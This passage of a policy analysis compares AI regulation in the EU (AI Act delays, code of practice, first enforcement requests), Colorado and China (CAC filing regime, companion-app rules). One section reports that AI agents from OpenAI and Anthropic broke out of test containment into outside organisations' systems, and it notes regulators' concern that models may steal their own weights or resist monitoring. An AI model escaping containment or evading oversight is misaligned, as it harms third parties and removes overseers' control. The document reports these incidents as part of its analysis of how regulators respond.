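The official explanation is that the rules could not have worked in August 2026. According to the adopted text, standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which threatened to make compliance much more expensive. The missed deadlines support this explanation, and so did some people outside industry. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes trade unions as well as employers, backed linking the dates to the standards. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop held shortly before the proposal, and found that both companies and civil society groups wanted timely guidance and standards. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study, but the civil society groups had no obvious reason to make excuses for companies.

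Critics see the postponement as a concession to business. The Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a drive for competitiveness, which gained force after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy. It carried out no separate impact assessment, calling the changes "technical in nature", and its consultations were brief. Most of those who wanted a later date in the consultations were business representatives, while NGOs and citizens opposed one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory blamed lobbying by large technology companies.

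The content of the Omnibus is better evidence for the critics than the lobbying, since industry lobbies on every law. Late standards do not explain why the Omnibus reduces companies' duty to train their staff, and they only partly explain the fixed dates. Under the Commission's version, the Annex III rules could have applied from summer 2027 if the standards had been ready that January, whereas the final version delays them until December 2027 regardless. An association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had asked for the two fixed dates in the final version. There is still a reasonable case for fixed dates, because companies can plan for them.

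Foreign pressure is harder to tie to any particular change in the Omnibus. The US government was attacking EU digital laws during the negotiations, but its main targets were the rules for online platforms.

Both readings are partly right, each about different parts of the law. Practical necessity explains why there was some delay, but it explains much less about the length of the delay or the changes to AI literacy. The Commission and national governments also created part of that necessity. The Commission was late with its own guidelines, and many of the governments that voted for the delay in the Council had not named their authorities.

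The EU could instead have let the rules apply in August 2026 and told authorities to enforce them leniently until the standards were ready, much as it had let the first bans apply before their guidelines came out. Customers could then have written the legal requirements into contracts, and the exemption for older systems would have covered fewer products. But careful companies would have had to guess what the rules meant, with little risk to careless ones. That is a fair reason to prefer a delay, though probably not one of sixteen months.

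A proposed delay can also weaken a law before the delay is adopted. Once the delay was proposed in November 2025, companies had good reason to think that the August 2026 deadline would be postponed, and to put off their preparations. In interviews finished before the proposal, Hacker and colleagues had recorded "calculated non-compliance" as a theme. They also recorded companies avoiding high-risk products altogether, so the rules were having some effect before they applied.

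### Colorado

When signing Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to improve it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. The act required developers and users of AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to carry out impact assessments and tell people when AI was involved. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

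Legislators tried to amend the law in the spring of 2025 and failed. They tried again that August, in a special session called mainly about the state budget, but could not agree on the content, so they passed a bill that changed only the start date, to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, set to start on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and mostly keeps duties to inform people, explain decisions that go against them, and offer some human review.

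Colorado did not have the EU's practical reasons for delay. Its law did not depend on standards bodies or approved assessors, and the attorney general's office existed long before the law. The 2025 postponement gave legislators and lobbyists more time to bargain, and the resulting deal removed the most demanding duties before any company had to perform them. The EU has so far kept nearly all of its high-risk requirements in the text of its law. If the standards and authorities are late again in 2027, EU legislators will have to decide whether to postpone again, this time with a precedent for doing so.

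## How do guidance and first enforcement steps change what the EU asks of model developers?

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but not its rules on general-purpose AI models, which developers of new models have had to follow since August 2, 2025. Two short articles contain nearly all of these duties, but developers work from a much longer set of documents that the European Commission and outside experts have since written. In August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions, some of which concern things that neither article mentions.

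### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries "systemic risk".

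The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, a label for the most capable models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of these models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and give the models and their physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity.

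An engineer could not tell from these phrases how much testing is enough, or whether "without undue delay" means a day or a month.

### From general phrases to specific tasks

Most of the detail on what the EU asks of model developers is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 participants. It has a chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

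The Act required the code by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Later that month, the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover, along with a template for the training summary. A template for reporting serious incidents followed in November.

| Words in the Act | Where the detail is | What it means for a developer |
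|---|---|---|
| "General-purpose AI model" | Guidelines | As a rule of thumb, a model trained with more than 10²³ operations that can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text |
| "Sufficiently detailed summary" of training content | Template (mandatory) | Among other things, list the top tenth of web domains by the amount of content taken from them |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Code | Send a first report within 2 days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |
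| "Adequate" cybersecurity | Code | Name the attackers the defences must withstand, and guard the weights against theft by outsiders, by staff and by the model itself |

Guidance that adds detail to a duty can also make it easier to meet. The summary of training data is meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, but a photographer whose small website supplied training images will probably not find the site in a list of the top tenth of domains.

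### One duty, from the Act to the regulator's letter

External testing is the demand on developers that has grown most beyond the Act's text. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It does not mention outside testers. Recital 114, in the Act's non-binding preamble, mentions independent external testing only as one possibility, alongside internal testing.

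Companies that sign the code must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. They may skip this only if they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Both exemptions could be wide, since "similarly safe" rests partly on comparable benchmark scores and there are few qualified evaluators.

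Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a compliance firm's account, reports that the AI Office then wrote to developers to ask what access they give external evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. A developer that gave an outside firm a week of chat access and then filed away the firm's report without reading it could argue that it had met Article 55, but it would have trouble answering those questions.

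The guidance is still becoming more detailed. The Commission has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be. According to its *Call for participants*, in late 2026 it was also looking for experts to advise on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company.

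A developer could still argue that it tests its models itself to the highest standard and that Article 55 requires nothing more. It might win in court, but it would first have to make that argument to the office that decides whether to open a case against it.

### What signing earns and what refusing costs

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach. Signing also has a practical advantage under the guidelines, because the Commission will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

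A company that rejects the code of practice has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with those in the code, so the code becomes the benchmark even for companies that reject it. They also warn that such a company may get more requests for information and for access to its models.

The AI Office seems to be using the code that way. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reads the first letters as expecting developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". The Act requires developers who haven't signed to find another way of complying with the Act, not the code, which is less demanding wherever the code goes further, as it does on outside testing. Mätzler's firm is paid to represent developers in the EU, so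 it has a reason to make the letters sound demanding, but it has also dealt with the AI Office on their behalf.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer had signed by that date. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets Article 53. It called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

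Meta was partly right that the code goes beyond the Act. But it is still bound by both articles after refusing to sign, and it lost any goodwill that signing would have brought.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall began only on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Legislators wrote this delay into the Act, so the delay itself did not soften the rules. The Commission did go a little further than the text by promising not to treat the code's signatories as in breach if they failed to carry out every commitment immediately. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

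Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach that year as very cooperative. This approach had limits in 2026, when the Commission wanted to examine new models with strong hacking abilities and could only ask companies to cooperate. The Decoder reported that talks with OpenAI were under way while cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. According to Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that complying with such requests would become mandatory in August.

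Compliance with the public duties was no better. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several large developers seemed slow to comply and that their disclosures were still vague. The Commission could not yet penalise any of them for this.

### New powers and a small staff

Since August 2 the AI Office, acting for the Commission, has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a developer to fix a problem, restrict a model or take it off the market, and propose a fine. The detailed rules for testing and fining took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They include how developers must provide access and how the Commission may appoint independent experts to help.

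Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office's staff is small by comparison. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. Even if all 38 have started, a single large developer can probably assign more lawyers and engineers to writing its answers than the office can assign to reading them.

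Still, the AI Office has some help that New York's consumer department lacked. It appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, for companies that build on other developers' models, and for whistleblowers, such as an engineer who knows that a developer skipped its tests.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described them as the Commission's first use of its new powers. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

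The Commission seems to have sent two sets of letters. According to Nemko Digital, one set asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including the training summary among other things, and the other asked selected developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the safety letters did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them, so informal talks may have replaced a formal request for a few companies.

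Mätzler notes that the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. In EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, as long as it does not give false answers. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, so the Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply with a request or for answering incompletely. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the rules themselves.

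The security questions show what "adequate" cybersecurity has come to mean. The AI Office asked developers for evidence of how they prevent theft of their models, including theft by another AI system. Virkkunen said in a speech on October 9 that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

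That last question arose because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems over the summer, during tests that were supposed to keep them contained.

The Commission escalated its response gradually. Officials quoted by Euronext said that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, and that it would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The companies voluntarily handed over documents. According to Constantin's summary, the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, but "investigating" is a loose word, because AFP described such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

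According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by Maximilian Henning, the Commission sent both companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. No model evaluation, order or fine involving either company appears to have become public by early December.

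So far this resembles the lower half of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with conversation first, then a formal question, then a second one.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Office has any authority over what happens during testing. They point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes pre-release research and testing from the whole Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from the two provisions that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If so, a developer whose unreleased model attacks someone may have broken other laws, but not Article 55.

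The opposing argument is that parts of Article 55 and Recital 114 would make little sense if developers had no duties until release. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

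Defenders of the narrow reading can fairly reply that the duties could attach when a company releases a model and then reach back to how the company developed it, so a model that never goes on sale would never fall under Article 55. The broad reading is therefore fairly strong for a model that later reaches the market but weak for one that stays in the laboratory. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent that escapes by accident.

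The AI Office may not need to win this argument in full. Stan reports that one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol. If either company was testing a model already on sale in Europe, it could hardly call that model a prototype. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that, under the Act's preamble, even a model that a developer uses only in-house may count as being on the market if that use is essential to a service the developer sells or affects people's rights. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify.

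Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act. A cautious company might do that without accepting that it had to. No court has ruled on whether the Act requires notification in such a case, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. The answer matters because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not yet released.

### Softening or hardening?

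The code both tightened and loosened the Act's demands. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. Drafters cut these to 10 during negotiations, but they merged some, so the count exaggerates the change. More importantly, each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which is also the weak point of California's SB 53. But the AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, and since August it can demand an explanation.

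In practice, the rules have become stricter mainly for companies that were already cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, reported their incidents to the Commission, and then got two rounds of questions. A developer that signed nothing and reported nothing would have given the AI Office much less to ask about. New York's department reviewed only employers that had published an audit, and the AI Office could end up doing something similar. The copyright letters are a better sign that enforcement can reach further, since they went to more companies than had signed the code a year earlier.

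Probably the largest remaining weakness is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out this weakness and call for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also urge EU leaders to follow the requests for information with the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office has the legal power to verify claims and impose these measures, but it has not yet publicly tested a developer's model or penalised a developer for a poor answer. For now, the stricter demands depend on developers believing that it would use those powers.

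## How did China's filing requirement become a form of permission?

Unlike the EU's rules for model developers, China's rules on generative AI have become stricter for almost anyone who wants to offer a chatbot to the public. Providers must file information with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). When the CAC introduced this requirement in 2022, companies could file up to ten working days after launch. Now officials test a new chatbot before launch, and the company waits until they are satisfied.

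### A form to send in after launch

Chinese authorities have long required people and companies to put things on record, a procedure called *beian*. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) gives construction projects, published books and car colours as examples. Most of these filings contain only basic details, and they are explicitly not licences.

The CAC brought algorithms into this system in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news stories an app shows. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study of the filing process by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, translates the main clause. It requires a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to report its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details "within 10 working days of providing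 services". A company could therefore launch its service and file the following week without breaking the rule.

The rules do not define the two phrases that decide who must file. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the phrases cover every AI service open to the public.

Sheehan traces the idea of the register to 2016, when a student died after a bogus treatment found through an advertisement on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a register nobody could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use may also have influenced the idea, since one expert the CAC consulted pointed to it.

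From the start, the CAC collected more than the rule listed. Under its user manual, companies name the datasets they trained on and say whether the data includes biometric features. It is less clear what officials could do with the answers. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites, staff at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

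### The 2023 draft and the final text

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI. The final version followed in July, signed by the CAC and six other agencies. Zhang compares the two texts in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* and finds the final one much softer.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
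|---|---|---|
| Products not open to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt, including those for businesses and universities |
| What the model produces | Provider must ensure "truthfulness and accuracy" | Provider must take "appropriate measures" |
| A model that produces illegal content | Provider must retrain it within three months | No three-month deadline |
| A user who breaks the rules | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may warn the user or limit some functions |

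The change to the accuracy requirement probably mattered most. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot's answers are true, so the draft would have put every provider in breach from its first day. The final text instead makes providers liable for carelessness. It still requires models to uphold "core socialist values".

Article 17 of the final text requires providers with "public opinion properties" to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 rules, which set a deadline of ten working days after launch. Anyone who compared only the published texts would have concluded that China had loosened its plans and left the filing requirement unchanged.

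### From filing to launch

A public chatbot now needs two filings. The first is the *algorithm filing* from 2022, which a company completes online with CAC templates. Bit Wise's sources describe it as largely a formality, and many products need nothing more. The second is the *large-model filing*, which did not appear in any published rule when it began. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

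Most of what outsiders know about the large-model filing comes from interviews Bit Wise held between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers agreed on the main steps but sometimes contradicted each other. Some said that the company starts the process, while others said that the CAC asks for the large-model filing after the algorithm filing.

The company first sends the CAC office in its province a security self-assessment, the terms of service, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. It then creates accounts so that officials can use the unreleased model. Some lawyers said that the CAC outsourced this testing, though Bit Wise could not identify the agencies involved. Nobody outside the process knows what questions the testers ask, but every insider interviewed expected political and other forbidden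 content to matter most.

If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. According to Sheehan, officials had no formal power to refuse a filing, but they could withhold their acceptance until they thought the model was safe enough.

The standard for passing was informal at first. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published a draft with numerical thresholds. Less than 4 percent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of the model's answers on sensitive subjects such as ideology and race had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by having its chatbot avoid politics.

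Once the CAC accepts a filing, it issues a number and adds the service to a public list. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list an app. A company that launches without filing risks a forced takedown, a fine and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. The large-model filing is therefore a de facto licence for public chatbots.

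In China, unlike in New York, an overloaded regulator is a problem for the company, because its product stays off the market while the filing is pending. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings.

### What has changed since the 2024 interviews

Generative AI products still require two filings, an algorithm filing with the central CAC and another with its provincial office, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a law firm's survey (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Pi and colleagues also describe repeated consultations and tests with local offices, "despite the absence of an explicit legal basis". Their study relies mainly on public documents, and they say they could not easily observe how officials check what companies submit. The detail about test accounts and retraining therefore still comes mostly from the 2024 interviews.

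The criteria for passing are more settled now. A national standard on generative AI safety took effect in 2025, and companies treat it as the benchmark for the large-model filing. In early 2024, a lawyer preparing a filing had to guess at much of what was required, and one company's experience could differ from another's three months earlier.

In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the large-model filing and reduce its cost to companies. An app that calls a model already on the CAC's list, such as a travel planner built on someone else's chatbot, now needs only a *registration* with the local office. Pi and colleagues describe registration as record-keeping without substantive approval beforehand, which is close to what the 2022 filing was supposed to be.

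App registration, the lighter procedure, is growing faster than large-model filing. In September and October 2026, officials accepted 133 large-model filings and 224 app registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement of Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Any app already online must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

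### How many filings, and how many failures?

The two available sets of figures count different things. One, from Pi and colleagues, covers the algorithm register, which had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About 88 percent of the entries concerned generative AI. Three-quarters of the organisations had a single entry, and Tencent had the most, with 33.

The CAC's list of generative AI services is much shorter because it covers only the large-model filing. It had 190 models in August 2024, according to Bit Wise. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports 346 services by the end of March 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025, along with 435 registered apps. The latest count, for October 31, 2026, is 1,245 services and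 955 registered apps.

The two sets give a rough idea of how far the stricter procedure reaches. Around 3,900 entries in the algorithm register were for generative AI services offered directly to users. At about the same time, the CAC's list had fewer than 1,200 filed services and registered apps combined. Entries do not match products exactly. Baidu, for example, filed its Ernie model twice, once for the public and once for business customers. Some services missing from the CAC's list may have been waiting to be added, and others may never have launched. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many services completed only the easier filing.

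Officials accepted 48 filings in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The increase could reflect faster reviews, more applicants or both.

These figures don't give a failure rate, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. Nobody outside the agency knows how many companies applied, when they applied or how many gave up. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again. By that standard, a company in its fifth round of retraining after eleven months has not failed, even though it still has no product.

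In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models and found that about 45 percent had filed successfully. The other 55 percent did not necessarily fail, because some developers may never have tried to file. Academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to release them. Other developers may have sold only to businesses or launched abroad first. As with New York's hiring law, nobody knows the right total to use in calculating the rate.

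Waiting time is probably the most useful figure that the CAC doesn't publish. If it listed each application date beside the acceptance date, outsiders could see whether the procedure takes three weeks or a year, and whether small companies wait longer than Tencent.

### The British register

The United Kingdom also has an algorithm register, but rules that create registers can differ widely in force. The British register covers government, and central departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with people directly.

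Nobody outside the department reviews the record, and a department that publishes nothing faces no penalty and can keep using the tool. Departments posted very few records before the government made the register compulsory in February 2024, with fewer than ten tools registered in 2022. By 2025, roughly eighty tools were registered.

In 2022 two English police forces registered a tool that helps officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. In the record, they listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that the forces had not added the assessment or updated the record, and learned from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

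British citizens can search the records and read about a tool's data and purpose, but a critic has to find a journalist, a campaign group or a member of Parliament to do anything about it. The CAC publishes its algorithm register as Word files that readers have to download and combine, with a short description of each algorithm. Chinese officials see far more than the public does, including training data and test results, and they can keep a product from launching.

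A House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews of entries in the British register and some penalty for missing ones. These would make the register more reliable but would not make it a licence, because departments could still use a tool before anyone had looked at its record.

### Is China's system lenient or strict?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy seem to disagree about the filing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, reporting lawyers' observation that many companies now "merely" register their security assessments with local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead of obtaining a licence. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes that officials treated registration "more like a licensing regime".

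Sheehan is right that the filing works as a licence for public chatbots, and Zhang may not disagree. In *The Promise and Perils*, Zhang calls the security assessment before launch a "licensing requirement" that no other country had. The more interesting disagreement is about how strict the whole system is.

Zhang argues that the 2023 rules did little to protect the Chinese public and were useful mainly as a signal. Chinese agencies have wide discretion, so companies and investors study new rules for hints about how officials will use it. The crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had made investors nervous. The final version of the CAC's strict draft was softer and was signed by agencies that wanted AI to grow, so investors could conclude that those agencies had won the argument. Zhang adds that the government invests in AI companies, buys their products and supplies them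 with data, which gives it little reason to be harsh. But the signal is not very firm, because the rules are "interim" and the government could tighten them later.

Much of this disagreement disappears once control of content is separated from control of other harms. On political content, the evidence supports Sheehan's view. The company must submit a list of blocked words, and its model's answers on sensitive subjects must meet a numerical threshold. Officials can also delay the launch until the model behaves as they want.

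Zhang's account fits better on several other harms. The 2023 rules tell companies not to infringe intellectual property when they train models, but they do not define infringement, which is the point in dispute in other countries. The rules also call on providers to combat addiction, but *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes this call as vague, with no details and no enforcement afterwards. A chatbot that kept lonely users talking for six hours a day could probably have passed the 2024 tests if it avoided forbidden subjects.

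China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms told platforms to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. That provision followed a magazine exposé of delivery drivers who ran red lights to meet their apps' deadlines. It was vague, but an engineering manager at one of the two big delivery companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two, reported in its filing that it calculates four delivery times and gives the driver the longest. Drivers still seem to work under gruelling conditions. Public anger probably did more than the filing to prompt these changes, though the filing let Meituan show that it had responded.

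A company that sells its model only to other businesses usually avoids the large-model filing, although some insiders told Bit Wise that officials had required it for a few business products. The filing process therefore gives companies a reason to sell to businesses, or to launch abroad while they wait.

Some of Zhang's 2024 argument is now dated. Singer and Sheehan, writing in February 2026, think that Chinese AI companies carry perhaps the highest compliance burden in the world, even though regulators have been simplifying it for three years. It is hard to call such a burden lenient. But this does not refute Zhang's point about protection, because a company can spend a great deal on satisfying content testers without making its users safer in other ways.

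### Paying companies to file

Local governments reward companies for completing the filing process, which supports Zhang's view that the rules also serve industrial policy. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises more than 200 filed models, or 30 percent of the country's total, as evidence of the city's success in AI.

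These incentives make the counts harder to interpret. A small company in Shenzhen may file an algorithm that hardly needs it because the subsidy is worth more than the effort of filing. City officials who boast about local filings would also like their own companies' filings to be accepted, which could make them more helpful or less demanding. Neither effect can be identified from the CAC's totals. The growth from 748 filings to 1,245 in ten months could partly reflect companies filing to get a credential.

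### The 2026 rules on human-like companions

The newest Chinese rules go well beyond political content to cover AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user, such as an app that plays a boyfriend. The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Five agencies published the final measures on April 10, and the rules took effect on July 15 (Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*).

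The draft covered any service that simulates human personality and engages in "emotional interaction". Almost every chatbot does that when a user talks about a divorce. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that the scope mattered because the draft required providers to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations, whereas existing standards let companies collect the data unless the user objected. Applying this rule to every chatbot would have seriously hurt Chinese AI companies.

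The final text is narrower. Cheng (2026) explains in *Farewell to "Cyber Lovers"?* that it covers only *sustained* emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, study tools and research tools fall outside it unless they involve such interaction.

The final text is stricter for children than the draft, which would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's permission. The final measures forbid providers to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they require a parent's consent for children under fourteen to use other human-like services. Providers must also remind any user who has been on for two hours to watch the time.

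The measures also include algorithm filing, and a service with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send a security assessment to its provincial CAC office.

#### What companies did

The largest companies went further than the measures required. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would shut down the "agents" in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on July 15, the day the measures took effect. These agents were characters that users could create or choose, each with a name, a personality and a memory. Tencent had already closed a similar feature on June 30. Doubao's notice gave "product adjustment" as the reason.

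Many of these agents were probably outside the scope of the measures. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily's *The Change in Human-like Interaction Services* (2026) that platforms were worried about mixed cases, such as a work tool that gradually turns into a companion. They could not check every agent that users had built, so they closed the feature to be safe. The companies themselves made the rules stricter in practice, and the vague wording encouraged this. Zhang also said that nobody has a measurable test for when a service is "inducing" addiction, or when a user's distress requires a person to step in.

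Adults lost services that the measures did not forbid. China Newsweek's *"Borderline" Content, Ended Overnight* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend died in a car accident in June. She built an agent with his voice and their shared memories, and the shutdown notice arrived four days after she finished it.

Other users switched apps. Beijing Daily's *How Supervision Can Take Hold Under the New "AI Companion" Rules* (2026) found them comparing replacements and asking how to transfer a character's personality, while app makers bought advertisements to attract them. Some also discussed how to get around the new apps' restrictions. The shutdowns may therefore have moved some people from a large general chatbot to a smaller app that offers little besides companionship.

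#### Signs of enforcement

Officials began acting before the measures took effect. In spring 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters tested several companion apps and found sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. By May 28, a district CAC office in Hangzhou had pressed one of the apps, EchoMe, to withdraw and fix the problems. EchoMe was still unavailable on July 21. Another app, MoMood, suspended service in May to make changes and returned with an age check. A commentator quoted in the same report said the CAC's Shanghai office had removed 14,000 agents.

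On July 20 the central CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Its targets included AI software whose characters produce suggestive or vulgar content, according to *AI Companion Investigation, Continued* (Peng, 2026). No fine under the companion measures appears to have become public by early December.

Compliance was patchy. On the first day, Beijing Daily's reporters found labels saying "AI" in small grey type that almost disappeared into the background. They called the number Xingye, a popular companion app, had posted for reporting harmful content, and a recording said it was out of service. A month later, for *AI Companion Rules, One Month On* (2026), Beijing News interviewed a girl in her last year of middle school who had four accounts on one app. Three were adult accounts, with no time limit and mostly romantic stories.

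Here too, officials acted visibly against sexual content, which a reporter can capture in a screenshot, and much less visibly against emotional dependence. The measures forbid providers to make dependence a goal, yet after about ten exchanges, Xingye offered Beijing Daily's reporter a character's "new secrets" for 400 of the app's diamonds, or 4 yuan. Xingye and its overseas version brought in about 35 percent of their parent company's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, so the company has a strong reason to keep users attached.

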